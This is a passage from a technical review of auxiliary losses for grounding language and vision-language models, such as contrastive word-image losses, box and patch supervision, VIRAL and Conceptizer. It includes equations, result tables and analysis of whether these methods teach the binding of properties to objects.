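Their 2024 method, LexiContrastive Grounding, applies this finding inside an ordinary next-token model. It takes the vectors from the first of six layers, where attention can reach only the two previous tokens, so each vector mainly represents one word. A separate vision network, which learned from unlabelled images and stays fixed, turns each picture into a single vector. The score between image i and token j of caption k is

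s(i, j, k) = (M_V v_i) · (M_L h_kj) / τ

where v_i is the image vector, h_kj is the first-layer vector of the token, and the matrices M_V and M_L and the positive number τ are learned. For a batch of n captioned images, the contrastive loss is

L_c = −½ Σ_i Σ_j [ log A_ij + log B_ij ]

A_ij = exp s(i, j, i) / Σ_k exp s(k, j, i)

B_ij = exp s(i, j, i) / [ exp s(i, j, i) + Σ_(k≠i) Σ_o exp s(i, o, k) ]

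A_ij is the probability of picking the right image for a token from all the images in the batch. B_ij is the probability of picking that token for the image over every token o in the other captions. If a token scores 3 with its own image and 1 with each of the three other images in the batch, A_ij is about 0.71. The published formula omits the minus sign and the logarithms. Minimising it as written would push words away from their own images, so the method almost certainly uses the usual logarithmic form.

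The full loss on captions is L_next-token + 0.3 L_c. The contrastive term trains only the word embeddings, the first layer, the two matrices and τ. The output layer uses the same word embeddings to predict the next token, so the visual information directly affects the predictions. Zhuang and colleagues describe this weight sharing as vital to the success of grounded models.

### What the contrastive loss improved

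Zhuang and colleagues trained some models only on captions, using between 4,300 and 2.1 million of them, and trained others on captions plus stories or child-directed speech without images. They then tested the second group on new stories or child-directed speech, again without images. LexiContrastive Grounding lowered perplexity by around 5% compared with models trained on the same amount of text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a 5% reduction is about 0.07 bits per token.

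It also predicted this text better than Vokenization, GIT and Flamingo did. When the models learned only from captions, it did better than text-only training, CLIP, GIT and Flamingo on two tests of word meaning, whatever the number of captions. One test compared the model's word similarities with human judgments, and the other used its word vectors to predict features that people list for a word. With few captions, the gains were smaller on two other tests, which covered relations such as synonymy and choosing a sensible context for a word. Vokenization was better at recognising relations between words when the models also learned from plain text. CLIP here was a small network trained from scratch on the same captions, so the results concern its training method rather than OpenAI's original model.

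The ablations varied λ, the layer, the attention span and whether the loss compared images with words or whole captions. The original settings generally worked best. None of the ablations paired captions with the wrong images, which would have been a check like the one Tan and Bansal made with shuffled vokens. The gains were larger for concrete words than for abstract ones, which is indirect evidence that the visual content mattered, because a loss that merely stabilised training would not be expected to help concrete words more. On a test of similarity between verbs, the grounded models did about as well as text-only ones, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to the limited information about actions in still photographs.

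All of this is evidence of better links between words and kinds of thing, but not of binding. Suppose the batch contains a picture of a red cube and a blue ball with the caption "a red cube and a blue ball". Every word of the caption has the same image vector as its target, and B_ij compares a word only with words from other captions, so nothing in the loss separates "red" from "blue" within the picture. If no other picture in the batch contains a cube, a vector that encodes only the presence of a cube is enough to match the word "cube".

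The loss could reward binding only if a batch contained both a picture with a red cube and a picture with a blue cube and a red ball. The vector for "cube" can draw on the word "red" just before it, so it could match the first picture better than the second. But batches of 128 captions from the web are unlikely to contain such pairs. The image vector would also have to record which object is red, and the whole-image vectors that Huang and colleagues examined did so only in part.

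### Predicting a word and its box

A box around the object provides the information that a whole-image vector leaves out. Ma, Pan and Chai (2023), in *World-to-Words*, trained a model called OctoBERT on 30,000 photographs with about 150,000 captions, in which annotators had linked phrases to boxes. OctoBERT combines the text and the image, proposes a set of objects, and lets the part that predicts words attend to those objects. It learns from three losses:

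- The masked-word loss trains it to fill in missing words, using both the rest of the caption and the image.
- The localisation loss trains it to draw boxes that match the annotators' boxes.
- The alignment loss trains it to predict which word positions each object belongs to, and to make the vectors of an object and its words more similar to each other than to those of unrelated objects and words.

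In the test, a model must fill in a noun or adjective hidden from an image's caption and draw a box around what the word refers to. In one example, the caption describes a smaller yellow boat with two people and a larger white boat with six. A model could fill in "boat" correctly while relying on the wrong boat. Ma and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct only if the word is right and the predicted box overlaps enough with the annotated one. They measure overlap as intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and require it to exceed 0.5.

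To find out what alignment contributes, the researchers trained a version of OctoBERT without the alignment loss. It learned to draw boxes but not to match them to words. They then fine-tuned it with the alignment loss so that it could be tested. The table also includes two systems built from existing models. It gives results in per cent for 60 words that appeared in training.

| Model | Right word | Right box | Both |
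|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBERT | 66.9 | 66.8 | 47.0 |
| OctoBERT, alignment added only in fine-tuning | 63.9 | 44.0 | 28.9 |
| VisualBERT, fine-tuned | 42.3 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| ViLT for the word, MDETR for the box | 64.7 | 31.1 | 19.8 |

Alignment during pre-training raised box accuracy by 23 points but word accuracy by only 3. Ma and colleagues emphasise that it also reduced the training needed. OctoBERT's boxes were better after 10,000 steps than those of the version without alignment after 100,000. In that comparison, the version without alignment was slightly better at predicting words alone, with a log perplexity of 1.41 against OctoBERT's 1.46.

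The last column makes it doubtful that the model uses the box it has found to name the object. If getting the word right and getting the box right were unrelated, OctoBERT would get both right in 0.669 × 0.668 = 44.7% of cases, and it actually did so in 47.0%. For the version without early alignment, the expected figure is 28.1% and the actual one 28.9%. A box can miss the required overlap and still be on the right object, which would hide some of the connection. But many of the words can be guessed from the caption. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the captions without images, got 47.9% right. Ma and colleagues also found that words with high perplexity for RoBERTa tended to have high perplexity for the vision-language models, and concluded that these models still rely heavily on the statistics of text.

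### Finding an object before learning its name

Ma and colleagues held back 31 words, such as "elephant" and "pizza", by removing from training every image whose caption contained one of them. The text encoder's earlier training text probably included these words, but OctoBERT was never trained on them paired with a picture. When one of these words was missing from a caption, OctoBERT found the right box 61% of the time under the scoring used in the table, and 53% when images with several boxes were scored more strictly. It named the object correctly only 4% of the time. For example, given an image of three men seated on an elephant, it located the elephant but filled in the missing word as "animal".

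This shows that OctoBERT can use the other words in a caption to identify the part of the picture a missing word refers to. The task does not require knowledge of the missing word itself, and general expectations about what people sit on may partly explain the result. The version without early alignment found the right box 39% of the time, so alignment improved this ability considerably.

In the next stage, both versions learned the new words from a few captioned images without boxes, using only the masked-word loss. Ma and colleagues measured the result with grounded log perplexity, which is the word's log perplexity minus the logarithm of the box overlap. Lower is better, and a poor box raises the score. These are the results for "pizza" and "circular" when the models learned one word at a time.

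| Word and version | No examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 24 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", early alignment | 10.70 | 1.47 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| "pizza", no early alignment | 9.59 | 2.21 | 2.54 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| "circular", early alignment | 15.21 | 1.59 | 1.07 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| "circular", no early alignment | 15.12 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.81 | 1.61 |

Early alignment helped most with 8 or 16 examples. The measure combines the word and the box, so part of this advantage must come from better boxes. The table doesn't show how much faster the model learned the word itself.

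Box targets differ between the two scenes with cubes and balls, so they meet a condition that whole images do not. The phrase "a red cube" has one box, which is the target for both "red" and "cube". When the colours are swapped, the box for "red" moves to the ball. A model could still find both boxes by looking separately for something red and something cube-shaped. It would need to combine the two features only if the picture contained another red thing or another cube. The picture with two boats is an example, since only the description that goes with "boat" shows which one the caption refers to. How much a model learns about binding from boxes therefore depends on how many training images contain several objects of the same kind.

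### Do pictures improve what a model knows from text?

Tan and Bansal also provide some of the strongest evidence against training on pictures. They fine-tuned existing vision-language models on the same four language tasks. VL-BERT and VisualBERT, which start from BERT's weights and continue training on images and captions, scored within 0.7 points of BERT on every task. BERT did equally well after Tan and Bansal added random noise to its weights, similar in size to the changes made by that training. On these tasks, training on pictures was no more useful than adding noise.

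One explanation is that captions are poor training text. A BERT trained only on captions scored 60.6 on the question-answering task, while one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text scored 77.9. If captions are the problem, pictures might help a model that could learn from them without training on so much caption text, which is the aim of vokenization. Similar evidence showed that earlier methods had not improved word learning, but LexiContrastive Grounding did improve the prediction of ordinary text. However, its largest training set had only about 50 million tokens of captions. In the 2023 experiments, the benefit of images shrank as the amount of training data grew, and LexiContrastive Grounding's gains have not been shown to persist at the scale of current models.

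General language tasks may not detect visual knowledge, because few of them depend on it. Norlund and colleagues' test of typical colours is more sensitive. When training left out the captions that revealed the colours, adding images raised accuracy from 46% to 54%, although the model saw no images during the test. The gain is modest, since the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across question wordings was 6 to 8 points. When training included those captions, adding images raised accuracy by only 2 points.

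Norlund and colleagues obtained 73% with a different procedure, in which the model first predicts the features of an imagined picture and then uses them to answer. With a real picture, they obtained 79%. The model may therefore hold visual knowledge that it cannot easily use when given only words. But the imagined features came from the text half of CLIP, which was trained on its own collection of captioned images. Norlund and colleagues did not filter those captions, so some of the colours may have come from words rather than images.

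Shahmohammadi and colleagues separated the effects of captions and images more directly, though they used older word vectors that do not depend on context. To train a mapping from text-based vectors to grounded ones, they had small networks predict captions forwards and backwards, starting from the image, and judge whether a caption matched its image. The average correlation with human judgments across six word-similarity tests, multiplied by 100, was as follows.

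| Word vectors | Original | Trained on captions | Trained on captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 56.7 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| fastText | 61.6 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Training on captions alone barely helped GloVe and made fastText much worse, so more text of the same kind cannot explain the improvement. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because caption-only training used only the forward prediction task. Grounded GloVe also improved from 28.3 to 37.4 on the verb test where Zhuang and colleagues found no benefit. Verb representations can evidently improve in some set-ups that use still photographs, but the difference in training tasks leaves it unclear whether the photographs are the cause.

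### Pictures of words

A more recent experiment shows how much a second modality can help even when it adds no information about the world. Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, presented the same question to a model as text, as synthetic speech and as an image of the printed words, with the same answer as the target each time. A question about where an author was born comes with a picture of the question, not of the author or the place. If L_m is the loss for version m, the combined loss is

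L = τ log [ ⅓ Σ_m exp(L_m / τ) ]

A very large τ gives the average of the three losses, and a smaller τ puts more weight on the version with the highest loss. With losses of 1, 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the third version receives 79% of the weight. After training, the model answers from text alone.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues taught Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model, facts about fictitious authors and then tested its recall with reworded questions. The model scored 42.3 after training on text alone and 57.5 after training on text, speech and image versions of the facts. Adding one text paraphrase of each question to the text-only training raised the score from 42.3 to 54.6, most of the gain from adding speech and images. Training on the paraphrases and all three versions together raised it to 73.9. The method also improved four language models that originally accepted only text, by an average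 of 17.8 points.

Their explanation is that each training example pushes the model's weights partly in a direction tied to the fact and partly in directions tied to how the question was presented. The share of the training gain that carries over to a reworded question is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

Here ρ is the share of the text version's surface features that survive rewording, and Π never falls when training includes another version. If the surface directions are independent of one another and as strong as the shared one, Π equals the number of versions. With ρ at 0.2, the share that carries over is then 0.6 with text alone and 0.8 with all three versions. The theory assumes that the relevant gradients stay the same during training. The gradients for different presentations of the same fact had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.01 for different facts, which partly supports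 the theory.

This training never connects a word to its referent, because the images show only letters. Better performance on text after training with images is therefore weak evidence of grounding unless the gain disappears when the images no longer match the words. Tan and Bansal tested this by shuffling their vokens, which removed nearly all of the benefit outside the duplicate-question task. A test of binding would need a finer mismatch, in which the picture keeps the same objects and colours but changes which object has which colour.

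## How are image positions supervised inside a vision-language model?

More recent work adds auxiliary losses at the image positions in the sequence, in vision-language models with billions of parameters. Some of these losses link image patches to a word or an answer. Others only preserve visual detail, so the model has to learn from its text loss which words describe that detail.

### How an image enters the sequence

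LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that many of these experiments use, has a typical design. Its vision encoder, CLIP, divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 patches and computes a feature vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors into the format of word embeddings. The resulting 576 visual tokens enter the language model before the question, and every layer processes them together with the text. Developers usually keep the vision encoder fixed and train the projector first, then the projector and language model together. Both stages use only the next-token loss on the text. If the answer is "yes", that loss has one or two terms, while the image occupies 576 positions.

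Each position can attend to earlier positions but not to later ones. The answer can therefore draw on both the image and the question. When the image comes before the question, a visual token's vector is the same whatever the question is.

The next-token loss has no gradient at the last layer's image vectors, as an earlier section explained. For the layer before it, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, derive an upper limit:

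‖∇_h(s) L_next-token‖ ≤ C Σ_j a_js ‖∇_h(j) L_next-token‖

Here h(s) is the vector of visual token s in the second-to-last layer, and h(j) is the last layer's vector at a text position j where the loss has a term. The weight a_js is the attention from j to s, and the constant C covers the rest of the layer's computation. If every text position gives a patch a tenth as much attention, the limit on the patch's training signal also falls to a tenth. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that in LLaVA-1.5, an average of 10.9% of the last answer token's attention went to the image, or about 0.02% per patch. In Qwen2.5-VL, the image's share was 2.3%.

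An upper limit doesn't show that the signal is too weak to be useful, because the constant may be large and the important patches may receive more attention than others. In *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of weak supervision directly by comparing LLaVA's internal image vectors with the vision encoder's output. The similarity dropped sharply after the early layers. They suggest that text-only training discards visual detail that doesn't help predict the text. For example, the colour of a flag doesn't help predict a caption that says only that people are holding a large flag. Lower similarity could also mean that the model has converted the same information into another form, so a better test is whether preserving the features improves the model's answers.

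### Directing the answer's attention

The KL attention loss trains the attention weights themselves. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take the attention from the last answer token to the visual tokens in layer l, rescale it to sum to 1, and average it over the attention heads to obtain a distribution Q^(l). They compare it with a target distribution P, which puts most of its weight on the patches that matter for the answer and a little on their neighbours:

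L_KL = (1/L) Σ_l Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i^(l))

L is the number of layers, and i indexes the patches. The loss is zero when the attention matches the target. For four patches with a target of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and evenly spread attention, the loss is 0.64 bits. The weight λ is 1.

The researchers computed some targets from the geometry of synthetic drawings. When the model counted how often two lines cross, the targets were the patches containing crossings. When it judged whether a line joins two labelled boxes, the targets were the patches along the line. For photographs, the researchers used existing annotations, either a point at the centre of an object or a box around it. From each box they took only the patches along its centre line. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters.

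| Task | Original model | Next-token fine-tuning | With KL attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | 47.62 | 62.64 | 70.23 |
| Tracing a line between two boxes | 49.62 | 53.82 | 62.21 |
| Locating a red cell in a grid | 6.12 | 28.57 | 44.90 |
| Pointing at an object in a photograph | 16.79 | 26.28 | 35.77 |
| Drawing a box around a described object | 90.05 | 90.65 | 91.45 |

The gains are large on the first four tasks, though some of the test sets are small. The grid task has 576 images, and the 80/20 split leaves about 115 for testing. Some of the improvement carried over to a related task. After training on the photographs, accuracy on the grid was 19.3% with the attention loss and 11.2% without it.

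On the line-crossing task, every value of λ between 0.25 and 1.5 did better than next-token fine-tuning alone. The choice of layers mattered more. Supervising all layers gave 70.2%, while supervising only layers 13 to 16 gave 63.0%, almost the same as training without the attention loss.

A common objection is that a model can attend to the right patch without using its content. The attention weight determines how much of a patch's vector enters the answer position, but not whether that vector contains the object's colour or whether later computation lets the colour affect the answer. Because of the rescaling, the loss also doesn't depend on how much attention the image receives in total. If the answer token in Qwen2.5-VL still gave 2.3% of its attention to the image, and 70% of that went to the right patch, the patch would receive only 1.6% of the token's attention.

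The line-crossing results support the objection. Next-token fine-tuning raised accuracy by 15 points, but the patches with crossings still received less attention than the average patch. The model evidently improved without concentrating attention there, perhaps because earlier layers had moved the information to other positions. In their later work on angles, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki themselves describe attention as an indirect and often unstable explanation of what a model relies on.

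### Making a patch decode to a word

Logit lens supervision trains the patch vectors instead of the attention between positions. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 as a diagnostic. It applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector, as if the model were about to produce a word at that position. For a patch vector, this gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If the patch shows part of a cat, "cat" should get a high probability.

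Esmaeilkhani and Latecki turn this expectation into a loss. Let v be a word, B the set of patches inside the box around the object, and h_s the last layer's vector for patch s:

L_lens = −(1/|B|) Σ_(s in B) log p(v | h_s) − (1/|not B|) Σ_(s not in B) log(1 − p(v | h_s))

The first term raises the probability of the word inside the box, and the second lowers it outside. The weight λ is 0.5. The output matrix stays fixed, so training has to move the patch vectors towards the words.

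The researchers trained mainly on RefCOCO and two related collections, which pair photographs with descriptions of particular objects. The comparison model also learned from the boxes, because its next-token targets were the box coordinates written as text. This is a good control because both models received the same information about where each object was, and only the lens loss applied it to the patches.

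To test the result, the researchers used the probabilities to mark the patches that matched a description. In Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap between the marked area and the object rose from 63.2% in the original model to 65.1% with next-token fine-tuning and 71.2% with the lens loss. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on questions about whether an object is present and tested them on POPE, a benchmark of such questions. Accuracy was 86.8% for the original model, 90.5% with next-token fine-tuning and 93.9% with the lens loss. However, POPE does not test binding, because a model could answer every question by recognizing only which objects are in the picture.

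The lens loss worked best at the last layer, whose vectors normally go to the output matrix. On POPE, the model scored 91.4% with the loss applied to layers 13 to 16 and 90.9% with it applied to the top four layers, little better than leaving it out.

### Using angles instead of probabilities

Probabilities have a disadvantage as targets because they must sum to 1. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki stress in their paper on the lens loss that raising the probability of "cat" does not suppress "kitten", but they write in their later paper on angles that it may. Moving a patch's vector towards "cat" can raise the raw scores of both words, because their rows in the output matrix are similar, but the extra probability for "cat" has to come from other words. Some visual tokens also have very long vectors, which can give high scores to words unrelated to the patch.

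The angular object-aware loss avoids both problems by using only the angle α between a patch's vector and the word's row in the output matrix:

g(α) = [cos m − cos(α + m)] / (1 + cos m)

L_angle = mean of g over the object's patches + mean of (1 − g) over all other patches

The margin m is 0.5 radians. The value of g is 0 when the vectors point the same way and about 0.72 when they are at right angles. Without the margin, the gradient would be proportional to sin α and would shrink toward zero as a patch aligned with its word. With the margin, it is proportional to sin(α + m), so it keeps pulling the patch toward the word even when they are nearly aligned.

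This loss has a weight of 2 and uses masks, which trace the outline of an object more closely than boxes do. The following results show how well the angles located the described objects in RefCOCO.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2% |
| Next-token loss | 66.8% |
| Next-token and angular loss, no margin | 67.9% |
| Next-token and angular loss, background patches only | 68.7% |
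| Next-token and angular loss, object patches only | 71.2% |
| Next-token and full angular loss | 73.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the margin. When a separate segmentation model supplied the masks, the overlap was 69.6%, so the method can work without human-drawn masks, though less well.

The improvement also extended to 24 categories with no counterpart among the object categories in the training images, including lemons, hamsters and grand pianos. For these, the overlap rose from 33.5% to 51.6%, compared with 35.2% for next-token fine-tuning. The original model had probably already learned these words and what the things look like. Training on other objects seems to have taught it to keep such information at the right patches, which is a more general skill than recognising the trained categories.

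### When the target puts a word in the wrong place

A box or mask marks the object a description refers to, but not which part of the picture each word describes. For "a woman in a blue shirt", Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the lens loss to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" separately, with the same box for all three. Patches that show the woman's face therefore have "blue" as a target too.

The problem is worse when a description mentions a second object. For "the cube beside the red ball", the box surrounds the cube, but a filter that selects nouns and adjectives would pick "cube", "red" and "ball". The loss would raise the probability of "red" on the cube and lower it on the ball, which is the opposite of what binding requires. RefCOCO descriptions often include spatial relations, so such cases could occur in training. Neither the lens paper nor the angular paper measures how often they do.

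The angular loss has a related difficulty, because Esmaeilkhani and Latecki average the words' directions when a description has several content words. "The red cube beside the blue ball" and "the blue ball beside the red cube" therefore have the same average, although the target is the cube in the first and the ball in the second. A model loses the same information when it represents a scene as the sum of its colours and shapes.

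Two objects of the same kind also produce conflicting targets. Suppose a picture contains two cats, each covering 50 of the 576 patches, and half the training descriptions refer to each cat. The visual tokens come before the description, so they can't depend on which cat it means. In the lens loss, a patch on one cat has an upward weight of 1/50 when the description refers to that cat and a downward weight of 1/526 when it refers to the other. The probability of "cat" that minimises the average loss is

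(1/50) / (1/50 + 1/526) = 0.91

The best solution is therefore to label both animals "cat", so only other words can distinguish them. If only one of them is grey, its patches can point towards both "grey" and "cat". That puts the colour and the kind of animal in the same place, which is useful for binding, but the model still has to combine them when it answers a question. Crowded pictures remain difficult. The lens paper reports that its maps locate people imprecisely when several of them fill much of the image.

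### Preserving visual detail without naming it

VIRAL, the method of Yoon and colleagues, needs no boxes, masks or labels. Its target is the set of features that a separate vision network, usually DINOv2, computes for the same image:

L_align = −(1/N) Σ_i cos(P(e_i), y_i)

Here e_i is the vector of visual token i at layer 16 of a 32-layer language model, y_i is the DINOv2 feature for the same patch, N is the number of patches, and P is a small trainable network that converts one format into the other. The weight λ is 0.5, and the extra loss lengthens training by about 3%. Adding the loss to the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.6% on What's Up, a test of spatial relations, and from 85.7% to 88.3% on POPE.

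The choice of target network affects results on MMVP, a benchmark of cases that features like CLIP's handle badly. Yoon and colleagues compared several ways of preserving visual features at layer 16, using CV-Bench as a more general test of counting and spatial relations.

| Change at layer 16 | CV-Bench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.82% | 28.20% |
| Add the projected CLIP features again, without an extra loss | 57.51% | 26.67% |
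| Align with CLIP features | 59.53% | 29.33% |
| Align with DINOv2 features | 59.67% | 33.33% |

Re-adding the CLIP features helped on CV-Bench but hurt on MMVP, and aligning with them brought only a small gain on MMVP. The researchers suggest that a model that retains CLIP's features also retains their weaknesses. The usefulness of an alignment loss is therefore limited by how informative its target features are.

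VIRAL's benefit on MMVP may also depend on the rest of the model. *Mitigating Visual Degradation in MLLMs via Spatial-Spectral Visual Anchor Learning* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that VIRAL lowered MMVP accuracy from 52.7% to 47.3% in a model combining SigLIP2, a newer vision encoder, with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Yoon and colleagues had found a gain of about five points with SigLIP2 and another language model, Vicuna. Yang and colleagues propose a rival method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. They also found that VIRAL did not stop internal image vectors from drifting away from the input features.

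VIRAL's effect depends on which layers it is applied to. MMVP accuracy was 26.5% with the loss at the last layer and 22.6% with it on layers 14 to 18 together, both lower than without VIRAL. The lens and angular losses work best at the last layer, probably because their targets are words, which that layer has to produce. VIRAL's targets are DINOv2 features, which may interfere with producing words.

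In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) preserve detail by training the model to repair corrupted visual tokens. Before the tokens enter the language model, the method mixes random noise into some and replaces others with a blank vector. A decoder attached to a middle layer then has to recover the original vision-encoder features. Noise mostly affects the visually prominent patches and blanking mostly affects the rest, because a visual token can't draw on later tokens to restore what it has lost. The main loss term is the squared distance between the recovered and original features, with both scaled to length 1. This equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the term rewards the same kind of alignment as VIRAL. Parikh and colleagues report better results on standard benchmarks and smaller accuracy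 drops on blurred or noisy images.

Neither VIRAL nor latent denoising can by itself teach a model which word goes with which object. If we swapped "red" and "blue" in every training question and answer, the photographs and the target features would stay the same. Because the visual tokens come before the text, the auxiliary loss and its gradient would also stay the same for any given state of the model. Only the next-token loss would change, so the model would have to learn from that loss that "blue" now means red.

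These losses can still make binding easier to learn. DINOv2's features for a picture of a red cube and a blue ball differ from those for the same picture with the colours swapped, and Huang and colleagues found that the patch vectors of such networks together contain almost all of the binding information. Some evidence also suggests that VIRAL makes the model depend more on where things are. When Yoon and colleagues shuffled the order of the visual tokens, the number of correct answers to 788 questions about spatial relations fell from 400 to 374 without VIRAL and from 414 to 360 with it. Position matters for binding because vision-language models use it to track objects, but this test did not change which object had which property.

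### Better maps and the answers they should support

If a loss gives the patches more accurate content and the model uses that content, its answers should also improve. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report results on RefCOCOg, a collection related to RefCOCO, for both the maps, which come from the patch vectors, and the answers, which are boxes that the model writes as coordinates.

| Model and training | Overlap of map with object | Correct written boxes |
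|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, next-token loss | 51.1% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with lens loss | 60.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, next-token loss | 54.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with lens loss | 65.9% | 87.3% |

The two measures are not directly comparable, and Qwen2.5-VL's written boxes had little room for improvement. LLaVA-1.5's boxes had plenty of room, yet they improved by only 0.6 points while its maps improved by 9.1. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have made little use of the better-localised information when it wrote coordinates. The information was sometimes used, however, since the lens loss reduced median error in pointing at the centre of an object by 29% for LLaVA-1.5 and 9% for Qwen2.5-VL. In a causal check, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also found that replacing the patches whose vectors best matched a description harmed answers more than replacing random patches.

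The losses do not appear to make models worse at answering general questions about images. On VQAv2, a standard test of this ability, Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.6 with next-token fine-tuning, 80.9 with the lens loss and 81.2 with the angular loss. The papers on these two losses conclude that the models keep their language ability, but they report no text-only tests. The paper on the KL attention loss reports no general benchmarks. Adding VIRAL to the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 left its score on MMStar unchanged and slightly raised its score on MME, both broad tests of image understanding.

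The papers on VIRAL and on the KL attention, lens and angular losses do not test reversed pairings, in which a familiar object has a property that conflicts with its usual one. The tests on lemons and grand pianos involve unfamiliar categories, but the objects can have their usual colours and surroundings. A model could do well on them and still call a purple lemon yellow because language makes that the more likely answer. The papers also lack a control with wrong targets, like Tan and Bansal's shuffled labels. Swapping the boxes of two objects in the same picture would keep the objects, words and box sizes the same, and show how much of the gain depends on putting each word in the right place.

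## How is a model trained to predict concept labels or entity states?

An auxiliary target can be a label for what a word means, or a list of facts about the things in a story, instead of something taken from a picture. Researchers can produce many such targets using dictionaries, game simulators and other language models. Neither kind connects words to anything the model perceives, but facts about a story do specify which thing has which property.

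### Supersenses in SenseBERT

Class-based language models of the early 1990s predicted a class for the next word and then a word within that class. SenseBERT (Levine et al., 2020) applied a similar idea to BERT. According to Zheng and Shani, it has an extra output that predicts one of 45 supersenses. These broad categories, such as animal, food or artifact, come from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings.

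WordNet lists the supersenses a word can have, but not the one it has in a particular sentence. SenseBERT therefore adds up the probabilities of all of them. If A(w) is the set for word w, the loss is

L_sense = −log Σ_(s in A(w)) p(s | context)

Suppose A("bass") contained only animal, food and artifact, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss would be −log₂(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.32 bits, and it would stay the same if the model swapped the probabilities of animal and artifact. Even in a sentence about fishing, the label does not show that this bass is a fish. The model can learn that only indirectly, for example from words with a single supersense that appear in similar sentences.

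### How Conceptizer builds its concepts

In Conceptizer, a word's targets depend on the sentence it appears in. Zheng and Shani collected up to 25 occurrences of each noun, verb and adjective from educational web pages, 2.33 million in all. Two large language models and WordNet proposed replacements for each word, and a third language model rejected those that would change the meaning of the sentence. Of 43 candidates for "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", it kept "protection", "prevention" and "care". It rejected "security" here but accepted it in 22 of the 25 sentences containing "safety".

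Each synonym has a weight that reflects how often the judge accepts it:

r = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of occurrences of the original word for which the synonym was a candidate, and k is the number of those for which the judge kept it. The judge kept "protection" 25 times out of 25, which gives it a weight of 0.96. It kept "prevention" 4 times out of 6 (0.63) and "care" 2 times out of 25 (0.11). The original word has a weight of 1.

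To build the vocabulary of concepts, Zheng and Shani grouped each word's synonym lists into senses, then merged senses of different words whose lists overlapped by at least a third. This gave 9,061 concepts of 2 to 169 words each. Concept 1450, for example, combines a sense of "bulwark" with a sense of "defence". It includes "safety", "protection", "prevention" and "security", but also "moat", "bunker" and "fortress", which would make little sense in advice about the sun. They used the same vocabulary for nine models from three families, with one to eight billion parameters.

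### From words to concepts and back

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, so Conceptizer has to convert them into probabilities of concepts. It divides each token's probability evenly among the concepts the token belongs to and adds up the parts:

p(c) = Σ_(v in c) p(v) / n_v

where n_v is the number of concepts that contain token v. In the sun example, the smallest Llama model gave "safety" and "protection" 32.1% each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so they contribute 3.57 and 1.46 percentage points to concept 1450. With small amounts from other words, the total is 5.23%.

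The target for the same concept is much higher. The four weights add up to 2.70, which makes the shares of "safety", "protection", "prevention" and "care" about 37%, 36%, 23% and 4%. "Safety" sends its whole share to the concept that contains the most accepted synonyms, in this case 1450. A synonym that also belongs to that concept sends half of its share there directly and spreads the other half evenly over all its concepts. "Care" does not belong to concept 1450 and adds nothing. The target is therefore

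q(1450) = 0.3705 + 0.3568 (½ + ½ · 1/22) + 0.2316 (½ + ½ · 1/8) = 0.687

The remaining 31.3% goes to 68 other concepts. The concept loss, which has a weight of 0.6 in the full objective, is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

L_concept = −Σ_c q(c) log p(c)

For concept 1450, the ratio of target to prediction is 68.7 / 5.23 = 13.1. The loss raises a token's score when the average of this ratio over all the token's concepts is above 1. The average is 1.58 for "safety" and 1.06 for "protection". The first adjustment equals the token's probability times the excess over 1, which gives 0.19 for "safety" and 0.02 for "protection". The two words started with the same probability, and much of the gap arises because "protection" belongs to more concepts. "Security", "fortress" and "bunker" also rise very slightly because they share concept 1450. The conversion therefore loses some of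 the judge's assessment of this sentence.

The prediction can never reach the target here, because every token in concept 1450 also belongs to at least one other concept, which limits the prediction for concept 1450 to 50%. About 58% of the targets for the Llama models exceed the corresponding limit, though training can still move predictions towards them.

The results after 50,000 steps were more mixed than the first step suggests. The Llama model gave "protection" a probability of 42.1%, compared with 38.6% after ordinary next-token training on the same text, but gave "safety" 25.5%, compared with 34.0%. The total for all four words was 71.4%, compared with 75.8% after ordinary training. In the smallest Falcon model the total was 47.4%, compared with 76.6%, while in the smallest Qwen model it was higher than after ordinary training. These figures come from a single position in the training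 text, so they are weak evidence about the average effect.

### Do the synonyms improve the model?

On Zheng and Shani's held-out text, Conceptizer raised the probability of synonyms. The typical total probability of a word's accepted synonyms, excluding the word itself, was 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as after next-token training. The same judge chose the synonyms for both the training and held-out text, so this result measures how well the training signal generalises and is not independent evidence that the model understands the words better.

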